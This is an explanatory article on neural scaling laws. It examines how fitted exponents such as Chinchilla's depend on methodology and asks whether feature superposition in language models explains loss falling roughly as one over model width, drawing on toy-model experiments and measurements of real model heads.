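# Can neural scaling laws be improved, and when would they stop? What superposition implies

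## Scaling laws, exponents and overlapping features

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that links a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. For large language models, this formula is a power law, which means that each time the model grows by a given factor, the part of the error that depends on its size shrinks by a fixed factor. Developers fit such laws to small training runs and use them to forecast the results of expensive ones. Researchers do not agree on why the power law appears. One candidate explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another.

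### Loss, width and depth

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential study from OpenAI, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next, averaged over many positions. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the correct token.

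The model turns each token into a vector, a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. The vector passes through ℓ layers, where ℓ is the model's depth, and each layer adjusts it based on the surrounding text. After the last layer is the language-model head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each row with the final vector to get one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

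Training adjusts the numbers in these matrices, called parameters, to reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with ℓ layers and width m has N ≈ 12ℓm² parameters, excluding the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion. The split between width and depth made little difference in their runs. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the 48-layer model's loss.

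### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used formula comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one equation to the final losses:

L = c_N / N^0.34 + c_D / D^0.28 + L0

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L0 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable; the fit put it at 1.69 nats. The term in N is the loss added by finite model size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The term in D is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The coefficients c_N and c_D are about 406 and 411, and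 the exponents are 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat DeepMind's own Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute, and the formula is named after Chinchilla.

The published numbers were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures and refitted the equation. They got exponents of 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02, and an L0 of 1.82. The original optimiser had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding the original data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The exponent for model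 size, which is the one relevant to superposition, hardly changed.

With the refitted values, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 nats for the Chinchilla model. Of this, 1.82 nats are irreducible, and model size and data account for about 0.08 each. Improving how loss scales with model size can therefore reduce only the 0.08 nats that come from model size.

### Exponent and coefficient

Halving the model-size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.34, but only 4 times as many at an exponent of 0.5. At an exponent of 0.34, cutting the coefficient c_N by 10% has the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by (1/0.9)^(1/0.34), or about 1.36, whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion.

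The table sets the model-size term at 1 for some starting size and follows it as the model grows.

| Parameters | Exponent 0.34 | Exponent 0.34, coefficient 10% smaller | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10× | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 100× | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000× | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

The smaller coefficient reduces the loss term by a tenth at every model size, while the reduction from the larger exponent keeps growing with size. At 100 times the starting size, a developer with the exponent of 0.34 would need another 8.7-fold increase in parameters to match the last column. However, a larger exponent is not always better. An architecture with an exponent of 0.5 but a term twice as large at the starting size would pull ahead only after the model had grown 76-fold.

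Exponents are also much less certain than reporting them to two decimal places implies. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.076 for model size, less than a quarter of the Chinchilla figure. Part of the gap arises because they fitted a single power law to the whole loss, without L0, the floor towards which the loss levels off. Leaving out the floor makes the fitted exponent smaller. In the refitted Chinchilla formula with unlimited data, the apparent exponent for the whole loss is 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, and their value lies between the two.

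The way researchers count parameters can also change the fitted exponent. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the Chinchilla parameter counts and refitted the formula each time. Multiplying every count by the same constant changed the coefficient but not the exponent. Adding a constant to every count did change the exponent, which rose from 0.199 to 0.481 as the constant went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million. Counts differ in roughly this way when one study includes the embedding matrix and another leaves it out.

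The exponents also depend on the form of the equation. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two newer grids of models. They found exponents for size and data of 0.34 and 0.31 on one grid, and 0.27 and 0.24 on the other. The formula fitted well in the middle of each grid but missed by several percent at the corners, where small models were trained for very long or large models very briefly. They then raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that size and data interact, which typically cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. With unlimited data, the loss above L0 then falls as N to the power −αk, where α is the exponent inside the bracket. The fitted αk is about 0.23 on the first grid and 0.13 on the second, well below the size exponents from the Chinchilla formula. The estimate of L0 also fell, from 1.75 to 1.14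 on the first grid, but no run came close enough to this floor to settle its value.

Even when the form of a scaling law is fixed, the data may not settle what it predicts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for parameter values that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better optimisation narrows the spread but does not always remove it. On one synthetic data set, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75. A claim that a new method raises the exponent by a few hundredths is therefore unconvincing unless the models being compared share the same training recipe and parameter count, and cover a wide range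 of sizes.

### What "improve" and "break down" can mean

Improving a scaling law may mean any of three things. A smaller coefficient lowers the whole loss curve by a constant proportion. A larger exponent means that each doubling of model size removes a larger share of the remaining error, though that share stays the same from one doubling to the next. If the loss fell faster than any power law, as an exponential does, the share would grow with each doubling. It also matters which part of the formula changes, because N combines width and depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) replaces N with separate terms for width and depth and adds a term for training time.

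"Breaking down" is just as vague, and its meanings have opposite consequences for a developer. It can mean that the curve flattens early, with the loss stalling above L0 while the formula predicts a further fall. It can mean that the term vanishes because the source of the error is gone past some size. The loss then drops below the old trend, which is good for the developer even though the power law has ended. It can also mean that the law still holds but the gains no longer repay their cost. On the refitted formula, doubling a model from 70 billion to 140 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.017 nats. Whether that is worth the money depends on prices and uses, which scaling laws don't include.

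A loss that levels off towards L0 belongs in none of these groups. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but pointed out that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero. The Chinchilla formula includes this flattening, so a plot of the total loss will curve even where the power law is exact. Detecting a breakdown requires subtracting L0 first, and the estimate of L0 is uncertain.

### Features and superposition

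Superposition concerns what the m numbers in a model's vectors represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the idea that a network represents features of its input as directions in its internal space. A feature might be that a token refers to a particular famous person, or that it is in a clause about music. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature applies. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. They define it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular.

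*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) introduces its theory with the example of a model that has three dimensions and six features to store. The model can give each of the three most frequent features its own axis, at right angles to the others so that they do not interfere with one another, and drop the other three features. Or it can keep all six as arrows in the same space. Six arrows in three dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Liu and colleagues call it weak when a model keeps only about as many features as it has dimensions, and strong when it keeps them all.

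The six features can be arranged as three pairs of opposite arrows: up and down, left and right, forward and back. Suppose "up" stands for dogs and "down" for tax law. A text about dogs then gives a reading of plus one for dogs and minus one for tax law, and a network that treats negative readings as zero makes no mistake. But if a text is about the taxation of dogs, the two arrows cancel and both features disappear.

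Small networks learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

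Overlap between features does harm only when they appear in the same input, which rare features seldom do. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of inputs appear together in 0.01%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists another condition alongside sparsity, which is that the network does not need to recover every feature exactly. The errors only need to be small enough not to spoil the prediction.

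A space of m dimensions holds only m directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with m. Language models need more than m directions. In the 48-layer model described above, the language-model head has 50,257 rows in a space of 1,600 dimensions, or about 31 tokens per dimension, and the model also has to store features more abstract than tokens.

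Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose that this crowding is a main source of the part of the loss that depends on model size, and that the resulting error is inversely proportional to the width. Unlike a fitted curve, a mechanism gives some basis for predicting what happens outside the range of the data. In the abstract of their conference talk, Liu and colleagues say it should help determine "when neural scaling laws can be improved and when they will break down". On their slides, they list the same two questions as "Speedup? Breaking down?" under the heading of hope and concerns.

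## Why overlap makes error fall in proportion to one over the width

Liu and colleagues found the inverse relation between error and width in a toy model, a network small enough to train about a thousand times under different conditions. The model is the compression network of Elhage and colleagues with minor changes. It has no transformer layers and predicts no text, so any error that remains after training comes from how it stores features.

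### The toy model

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature:

x_i = u_i v_i

Here u_i is 1 if feature i is present, which happens with probability p_i, and 0 otherwise. The feature's strength, v_i, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Features are numbered from most to least common. In most runs the probabilities p_i add up to 1, so an input has one active feature on average and is mostly zeros.

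The network compresses this list into a vector h with m numbers, where m is much smaller than n:

h = Wᵀx

The matrix W has n rows and m columns. Its row W_i is the direction that represents feature i, and h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. To recover the list, the network uses the same matrix again:

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

It takes the dot product of h with every row, adds a learned constant b_i, the bias, and replaces negative results with zero, which is what the function ReLU does. For a single feature this works out as

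y_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The term |W_i|² x_i is the signal, and the sum over the other features is interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss, which is the sum of the squared errors (y_i − x_i)², averaged over inputs. If all the rows had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, there would be no interference and the network could copy its input perfectly, but at most m rows can be at right angles to one another.

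*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p and has strength 1 when present. A network that stores one feature and outputs zero for the other has an expected squared error of p. A network that stores them as opposites, like dogs and tax law in the earlier example, misses both features, but only when they are present together, so its expected error is 2p². If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, the expected error is 0.01 for the first network and 0.0002 for the second.

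This saving depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that without it, no linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either feature. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) compared linear and nonlinear versions with many equally frequent features. In the linear version, the loss falls linearly with width and reaches zero only when there are as many dimensions as features. With 50,000 features, widening such a network from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would remove only about 2% of its loss.

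### Setting the degree of superposition

Sparser data lead to more superposition, so it is hard to tell whether a change in loss comes from the data or from the overlap. Liu and colleagues separated the two with weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. The value of γ sets its strength.

When γ is positive, each row of W shrinks by a small fraction at each step. The rows of frequent features recover because they reduce the loss on many inputs, while the rows of rare features shrink towards zero. When γ is negative, Liu and colleagues use a different rule that lengthens rows shorter than 1 and shortens rows longer than 1. Every feature, however rare, then keeps a row of roughly unit length.

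After training, the row lengths cluster near 0 and near 1, so Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its row is longer than one half. With negative γ the network represents nearly all n features, and with sufficiently positive γ only about m. γ had this effect for all the frequency distributions and widths they tried. A γ of about 0.5 came closest to the ideal weak case of m perpendicular features. Stronger decay also erased features that the network still had room for.

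Weak superposition in these experiments therefore results from weight decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) prove in *Emergent phases of superposition* that it is never the best solution for sparse, independent features of equal frequency. If a network stores m features at right angles, adding another as the exact opposite of an existing one removes error in proportion to p, the probability that the added feature is present. It also adds error in proportion to p², the probability that both features are present. For strengths between 0 and 2, the error removed is about 1/p times the error added, or about 10,000 times if each feature appears once in 10,000 inputs.

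### The loss from dropped features

Suppose a network in weak superposition stores the m most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the others. Its error on a dropped feature is the whole of x_i. The average of x_i² is p_i times the average of v², and for a strength between 0 and 2 that average is 4/3. The loss is therefore

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

The output for a dropped feature could also be a small constant equal to the feature's average value. Guo and colleagues' exact formula includes this correction, which lowers each term by p_i² and is negligible for rare features.

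Width affects this loss only by moving the cut-off further down the list of features. How quickly the loss falls depends entirely on how much frequency lies beyond the cut-off. If p_i = c/i^α with α above 1, an integral gives a good approximation to the sum:

Σ_{i>m} p_i ≈ c/(α − 1) × (1/m^(α−1) − 1/n^(α−1))

When n is much larger than m, the term in n is negligible and the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α−1), so the width exponent is α − 1.

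For α = 1.2 the width exponent is 0.2, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.2), or 32, times the width. A network with 1,000 dimensions would need 32,000, assuming a practically endless list of features. If the list stopped at 50,000, the term in n would matter, and a width of about 4,900 would be enough to halve the loss. On logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, the curve would bend downwards as m approached n.

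Liu and colleagues summarise the weak case on their slides as "Power law in, power law out". Other frequency distributions do not give a power law in the loss. If p_i is proportional to e^(−i/400), the loss falls exponentially with width, and a network that stores the top 1,024 of 10,240 features removes 92% of it. If p_i falls in a straight line from the first feature to the last, the loss is proportional to (1 − m/n)², and storing the top tenth of the features removes only 19%. Even a power law in the frequencies does not give one in the loss if it is too flat. At α = 1, the loss falls only with the logarithm of the width.

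### The loss from overlapping features

In strong superposition every feature is represented, so the loss has to come from interference. Suppose every row W_i has length 1, and only feature j is active, with strength v. The correct output for any other feature i is zero, but the model computes (W_i·W_j)v + b_i before applying the ReLU. Since the loss counts squared errors, the loss from interference depends on the squared overlap (W_i·W_j)².

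For two random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is exactly 1/m. If we choose the coordinate axes so that W_j points along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of W_i. Because W_i has length 1, the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each squared coordinate has the same average, 1/m. In 1,000 dimensions the average squared overlap is 0.001, the typical overlap is its square root, about 0.032, and the typical angle between two directions is about 88 degrees.

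A single disturbance of this size would hardly matter, but each active feature disturbs all the others. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps with one active feature add up to about 50. The ReLU removes the negative readings, about half of them, which leaves a squared error of about 25. Without any other correction, the network would do better to output zero everywhere, since missing a signal of strength 1 adds a squared error of only 1.

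The bias solves this problem. Suppose b_i is −0.1 for every feature, about three times the typical overlap in size. If the overlaps follow a bell curve, only about 40 of the 50,000 readings remain above zero, and their squared errors add up to about 0.006. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.9, which adds a squared error of 0.01.

If the network is four times as wide, with 4,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is half as large, so half the bias is enough. The active feature then has a reading of 0.95, with a squared error of 0.0025, and the error from the remaining false readings falls to 0.0014. Both errors are a quarter of what they were. The ReLU and the bias reduce the loss by the same large factor at both widths, so they change the coefficient and leave the exponent at 1.

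The bell curve in this example is a reasonable approximation when there are many features. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on features of equal frequency and found that the interference at each output came closer to a bell curve as the number of features grew. The loss then depends only on the strength of the signal, the bias and the overall spread of the interference, not on the details of individual overlaps. To check this, they built a weight matrix by hand with the right statistics but a regular pattern instead of a random one. With the signal strength and bias optimised, its loss matched that of the trained networks. They also argue that for very sparse data, replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately can improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

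Guo and colleagues derive the loss for equally frequent features, including the ReLU, the bias and the row lengths. They treat interference as bell-shaped noise and find the bias and length that minimise the loss. As in the example, the best bias is a multiple of the typical interference and shrinks with it. When the width is much larger than the number of active features and much smaller than the total number of features, the loss is a coefficient divided by m, and the coefficient depends on how many features are active at once.

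There is a more rigorous result for a simpler task, in which each feature is either on or off and the readout only has to identify which are on. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a small negative bias and evenly spread directions, the readout does this with high probability, provided that not too many features are on at once. This supports the error-correcting role of the bias but does not by itself give the rate at which squared error falls.

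The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width m when the tolerated overlap stays fixed. This is consistent with the inverse relation, which applies when the number of features stays fixed. Adding dimensions then reduces the overlap between features, and the squared overlap falls as 1/m. Scaling a language model is closer to this second case, since a larger model processes the same language.

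### How much better than random a network can do

Training might find an arrangement with much less overlap than random directions have. The Welch bound, a result from 1974, limits how much less. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with ν larger than m, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

Shi and colleagues give a short proof, which also shows that the average squared overlap cannot be lower than this. The proof uses a table of ν rows and ν columns containing the dot products of all the vectors with one another. Each diagonal entry is 1, the dot product of a vector with itself. Because the vectors lie in m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to ν, the sum of the diagonal. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has its smallest value, ν²/m, when the m eigenvalues all equal ν/m.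 Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries, ν(ν − 1), gives the bound.

A set of unit vectors whose average squared overlap reaches this minimum is a tight frame. Its vectors cover all directions evenly. If all the overlaps also have the same absolute value, the set is an equiangular tight frame, and its largest overlap is as small as the bound allows. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another are an example. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2 and a squared overlap of 1/4, which matches the formula for ν = 3 and m = 2.

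An equiangular tight frame in m dimensions can have at most m(m+1)/2 vectors, and for many smaller numbers of vectors no such frame exists. In a plane the limit is three. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' network learned has five vectors, so it cannot be equiangular, but it is still a tight frame. Its squared overlaps are about 0.10 for neighbouring vectors and 0.65 for the others, and their average of 0.375 is the lowest possible for five vectors in a plane. Going over the limit makes some pairs overlap more than others, but does not by itself raise the average above its minimum. In 1,000 dimensions the limit is 500,500 vectors, ten times the vocabulary of a typical early language model.

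For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.00098, compared with 0.001 for random directions, so even a perfect arrangement would reduce the average squared overlap by only 2%. The table shows how both values change as the width grows, alongside the loss in weak superposition at α = 1.2. That loss is set to 1 at the starting width and assumes infinitely many features.

| Width | Squared overlap, random directions | Squared overlap, best packing of 50,000 | Weak-superposition loss, α = 1.2 |
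|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00098 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00048 | 0.87 |
| 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00023 | 0.76 |
| 32,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.50 |

Doubling the width halves the squared overlap in either packing, but in weak superposition it reduces the loss by only 13%. The best packing has clearly less overlap than the random one only in the last row, where there are nearly as many dimensions as features. When features far outnumber dimensions and matter about equally, a better arrangement cannot change the exponent. When feature frequencies are very skewed, a network can gain more by giving common features extra room, and the exponent can then rise above 1.

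### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on two sets of trained networks. The smaller networks had n = 1,000 features and six widths from 10 to 100. For each width, they tried ten values of γ from −1 to 1 and 17 values of the frequency exponent α from 0 to 2, making 1,020 combinations in all. Each network trained for 20,000 steps on freshly generated data, so it could not memorise a fixed sample.

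With positive γ, the measured loss was slightly above the total for dropped features because the networks did not keep exactly the most frequent ones. In the nine settings nearest the ideal weak case, the fitted width exponents were close to α − 1. With negative γ, the width exponent stayed near 1 over a wide range of α and rose only when the frequencies were very skewed.

The larger networks had n = 10,240 features and widths that doubled from 8 to 1,024. Liu and colleagues trained them on three feature-frequency distributions: exponential, with p_i proportional to e^(−i/400); a power law with α = 1.2; and a linear decrease from the first feature to the last. For each distribution, they used γ = 0.1 for weak superposition and γ = −1 for strong. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss, which they fitted using just the five largest widths. Under strong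 superposition, the losses were lower and close to a power law for all three distributions.

| Feature frequencies | Width exponent in strong superposition |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Straight line | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

These results are good evidence that the exponent no longer depends much on the data, since the same distributions gave completely different curves in the weak case. They are weaker evidence that the exponent is exactly 1. The fits for the power-law and straight-line frequencies leave out the two smallest widths. The argument from random directions should apply best to the straight-line distribution, which is the flattest of the three, yet its exponent falls below 1 by more than twice the stated uncertainty.

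*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 in a related model, for widths from 32 to 512, and describes it as roughly inverse scaling. Over that 16-fold range, an exponent of 1.3 reduces the loss 37-fold rather than 16-fold, so the difference from 1 is substantial. Guo and colleagues, using 10,000 equally frequent features, again found that the loss falls approximately as 1/m once the network is wide enough to represent every feature.

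Liu and colleagues also checked the geometry directly and found that, in strong superposition, the rows of frequent features were slightly longer than 1 and those of rare features slightly shorter. The number of longer rows was far greater than the width m. It grew roughly as m²/2, close to the limit for an equiangular tight frame, until it included all the features. The average squared overlap among the longer rows matched the Welch bound. Rarer features overlapped more, which sometimes raised the average for all features above 1/m, but that average still fell in proportion to 1/m.

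The m²/2 limit does not seem to be why the exponent stays near 1. Liu and colleagues repeated the smaller experiment with widths from 50 to 150, all large enough for the limit to exceed the number of features, 1,000. The exponent was still about 1 when α was below 1.5.

Earlier theories also predict an exponent of 1, but they assume that many neurons perform the same task and that their random errors partly cancel when averaged. Measuring that exponent is therefore not enough to show that superposition caused it. On their slides, Liu and colleagues describe the earlier theories as covering a different limit, since superposition concerns too few neurons for too many features. In the toy model, the measured overlaps favour superposition as the explanation.

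Liu and colleagues could not solve for the W and b that minimise the loss. Instead, they simplify the data so that each input has exactly one active feature, assume a plausible arrangement of the rows of W, and work out how the loss of that arrangement depends on width. They can explain why the exponent should be 1 when well-separated features dominate the loss, and why it should be larger when the crowded, rare features dominate. But they cannot predict where one case changes to the other, and their rule for the exponent is a summary of their measurements.

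The solutions of Cowsik and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues fill part of this gap, but both require features to be equally frequent. When Guo and colleagues extended their approximation to unequal frequencies, it predicted that skew would not affect the loss in wide networks. In their experiments, the loss fell as the skew increased, because frequent features took up more of the space and suffered less interference. They explained the direction of this effect with a calculation that is accurate only for small differences in frequency. Word frequencies differ by factors of many thousands, and so far only experiments support the inverse relation for data that skewed.

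## How well the account fits real language models

Researchers choose the features of a toy model and can measure every overlap between them, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. Liu and colleagues therefore study the language-model head, where each token has its own row and so its own direction. They treat tokens as the features, which they call a naive mapping, so the number of features, n, is the vocabulary size.

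They examined four families of openly available models: OPT, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters; Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion; Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion; and the four sizes of GPT-2.

### Rows, overlaps and token frequencies

A head in weak superposition would have rows of almost zero length for the tokens it does not represent. Liu and colleagues found no such rows in any of the models, and each model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, so they conclude that the heads are in strong superposition.

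To measure overlap, they scaled every row to length 1, took the dot product of every pair of rows and averaged the squares. The averages fell roughly as 1/m, but no line was fitted to them because they were so noisy.

Together, the two results rule out a head that has discarded its rare tokens, but they cannot show that overlap causes the loss. A head filled with random numbers before any training would also have no zero rows and an average squared overlap of about 1/m.

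For the toy model's loss to fall as 1/m, the feature frequencies must also not be too skewed. Liu and colleagues counted a million tokens for each combination of four text collections and the four model families' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The frequency exponent was close to 1 every time, well within the range where the toy model's loss fell as 1/m.

### From squared error to cross-entropy

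The toy model's loss is a squared error, while language models use a logarithmic loss called cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues argue that overlap affects both in the same way. Suppose the final vector has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the correct token, i. That token gets a score of |W_i|. Any other token j gets the score

s_j = W_i·W_j / |W_i|

which would be zero without overlap. The softmax function then gives a loss of

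L = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(s_j − |W_i|))

When s_j is small, e^(s_j) is approximately 1 + s_j + s_j²/2. The terms in s_j mostly cancel because some overlaps are positive and others negative. They leave a small positive remainder, since tokens that can continue the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", end up slightly closer together. The lowest-order term that depends on width is

½ e^(−|W_i|) Σ_{j≠i} s_j²

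This term is proportional to the squared overlap, so it falls as 1/m provided the row lengths don't change as the width grows. In the four families, the average row length varied little with model size.

The calculation is only a sketch. It leaves out every error the layers make, and its last step requires n·e^(−|W_i|) to be small. For 50,257 tokens, that quantity is about 0.1 when the rows have length 13.

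### The fitted width exponent

Liu and colleagues measured the loss of each model on four text collections, using 10,000 passages of up to 2,048 tokens from each. When they plotted loss against 1/m, the points for one family on one collection lay close to a straight line. The lines had similar slopes but did not reach zero at infinite width, and they met the axis at different heights. This suggested the formula

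L = c_m / m^α_m + constant

The fit uses one coefficient and one exponent for all models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The constant covers everything that does not depend on model size, including the irreducible loss. With these 18 free parameters, the fit gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, so a tenfold increase in width divides the width term by about 8, compared with 10 for an exponent of 1.

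The stated error of 0.04 does not include uncertainty about the formula itself. As with the Chinchilla formula, a different constant would change the exponent, and the constants here are extrapolations to infinite width. A family's constant can account for the loss from limited training only if all its models were trained for equally long. The Pythia models were, for 143,000 steps each. The families also split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not quite comparable, yet the fit uses one coefficient for all of them.

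The second estimate comes from the Chinchilla models. Liu and colleagues found that the models' parameter count N grows with width m as N ∝ m^(2.52 ± 0.03). In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the size term falls as 1/N^(0.35 ± 0.02). Substituting the first relation into the second gives a width exponent of 2.52 × 0.35, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

The estimated width exponent depends on how the models grow and on which scaling formula is used. The exponent linking parameters to width is 2.51 across the four open families, but closer to 3 among their largest models. A value of 3 would give a width exponent of 1.05. The formula of Videau and colleagues, in which size and data interact, gave size exponents of 0.23 and 0.13. If those models widened at the same rate as Chinchilla's, the width exponents would be only 0.58 and 0.33.

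The exponents measured on real models, 0.91 and 0.88, are compatible with the theory, but even at face value they test it only weakly, because many other values would have been compatible too. Toy models in strong superposition have produced exponents from 0.89 to 1.30, the highest of them in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*.

### Whether tokens can stand in for features

A language model has to represent much more than tokens. For example, it may need to track whether a passage is ironic or which person a pronoun refers to, and neither has its own row in the language model head. Liu and colleagues answer that the vocabulary size may be a lower bound on the number of independent things in language.

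This preserves the prediction, because in the toy model the loss still falls as 1/m when n is larger. But it weakens the evidence, because the measured frequency exponent of 1 is for tokens, and the frequencies of more abstract features could fall more or less steeply.

Models with a very small vocabulary offer a rough check. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers that read text one byte at a time, so the vocabulary had 256 entries. Many of the models were wider than 256, so the output head had room to give every byte a direction at right angles to all the others. If bytes were the only features, the loss from overlap should have disappeared. The table shows three of their six-layer models.

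| Parameters | Width | Bytes processed in training | Validation loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 520 | 1.9 billion | 1.075 |
| 30 million | 672 | 2.9 billion | 1.037 |
| 50 million | 828 | 4.8 billion | 0.994 |

The loss kept falling even when the models' width was two to three times the vocabulary size. The larger models also trained on more text, so width does not explain the whole improvement. Still, either these models have many more features than bytes, or something other than superposition makes width useful. These results do not fit well with the idea that the features are literally tokens.

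### Beyond the language-model head

Most of a large model's parameters are in the layers before the head. In their September 2026 review of feature superposition, Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure intermediate layers. They accept the analysis as support for one interpretation of the head, but not as an explanation of how loss scales throughout the network.

Some evidence comes from inside the layers of the same four families. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of independently trained models. They looked for pairs of neurons, one from each model, that were each other's closest match based on when they became active. The number of matching neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, going from 40,000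 neurons to 2 million gives about ten times as many matching neurons, but their share of all neurons falls by a factor of about five.

The matching neurons became more selective as the models grew, with each one's output concentrated on fewer tokens. The other neurons remained unselective. Untrained networks had few matches and no trend with size.

One would expect this pattern if the most important features get their own neurons while a growing number of less important features share the rest. But Dravid and colleagues assume superposition in their explanation, and they do not test whether the loss falls as 1/m.

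This explanation also raises a difficulty. It assumes that a feature's importance falls as a power of its rank, and the measured growth rates imply a power between about 1.4 and 2. Importance is not the same as frequency, but if frequency fell with a power of about 2, the toy model would predict a width exponent above 1.

Layers must also compute new features, while the toy model only stores and recovers existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest, much like a network in weak superposition. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it shared its neurons among all the features.

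Sparse features alone therefore did not make this network share neurons for computation. A transformer's layers might drop features that its head keeps, and measuring the head would not reveal this.

Liu and colleagues reply that they set out to explain only the loss from representation. They expect the layers to add a separate loss that depends on depth, and they leave that loss to later work.

### Width and depth grow together

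In all four families, wider models generally have more layers. Since the number of parameters N is roughly proportional to ℓm², N ∝ m^2.52 means that depth ℓ in the Chinchilla models grows with width m as about m^0.52. A fit that uses only width therefore attributes any effect of the extra layers to width. For example, a loss that depended only on depth and fell as 1/ℓ^1.7 would produce the same width exponent of 0.88.

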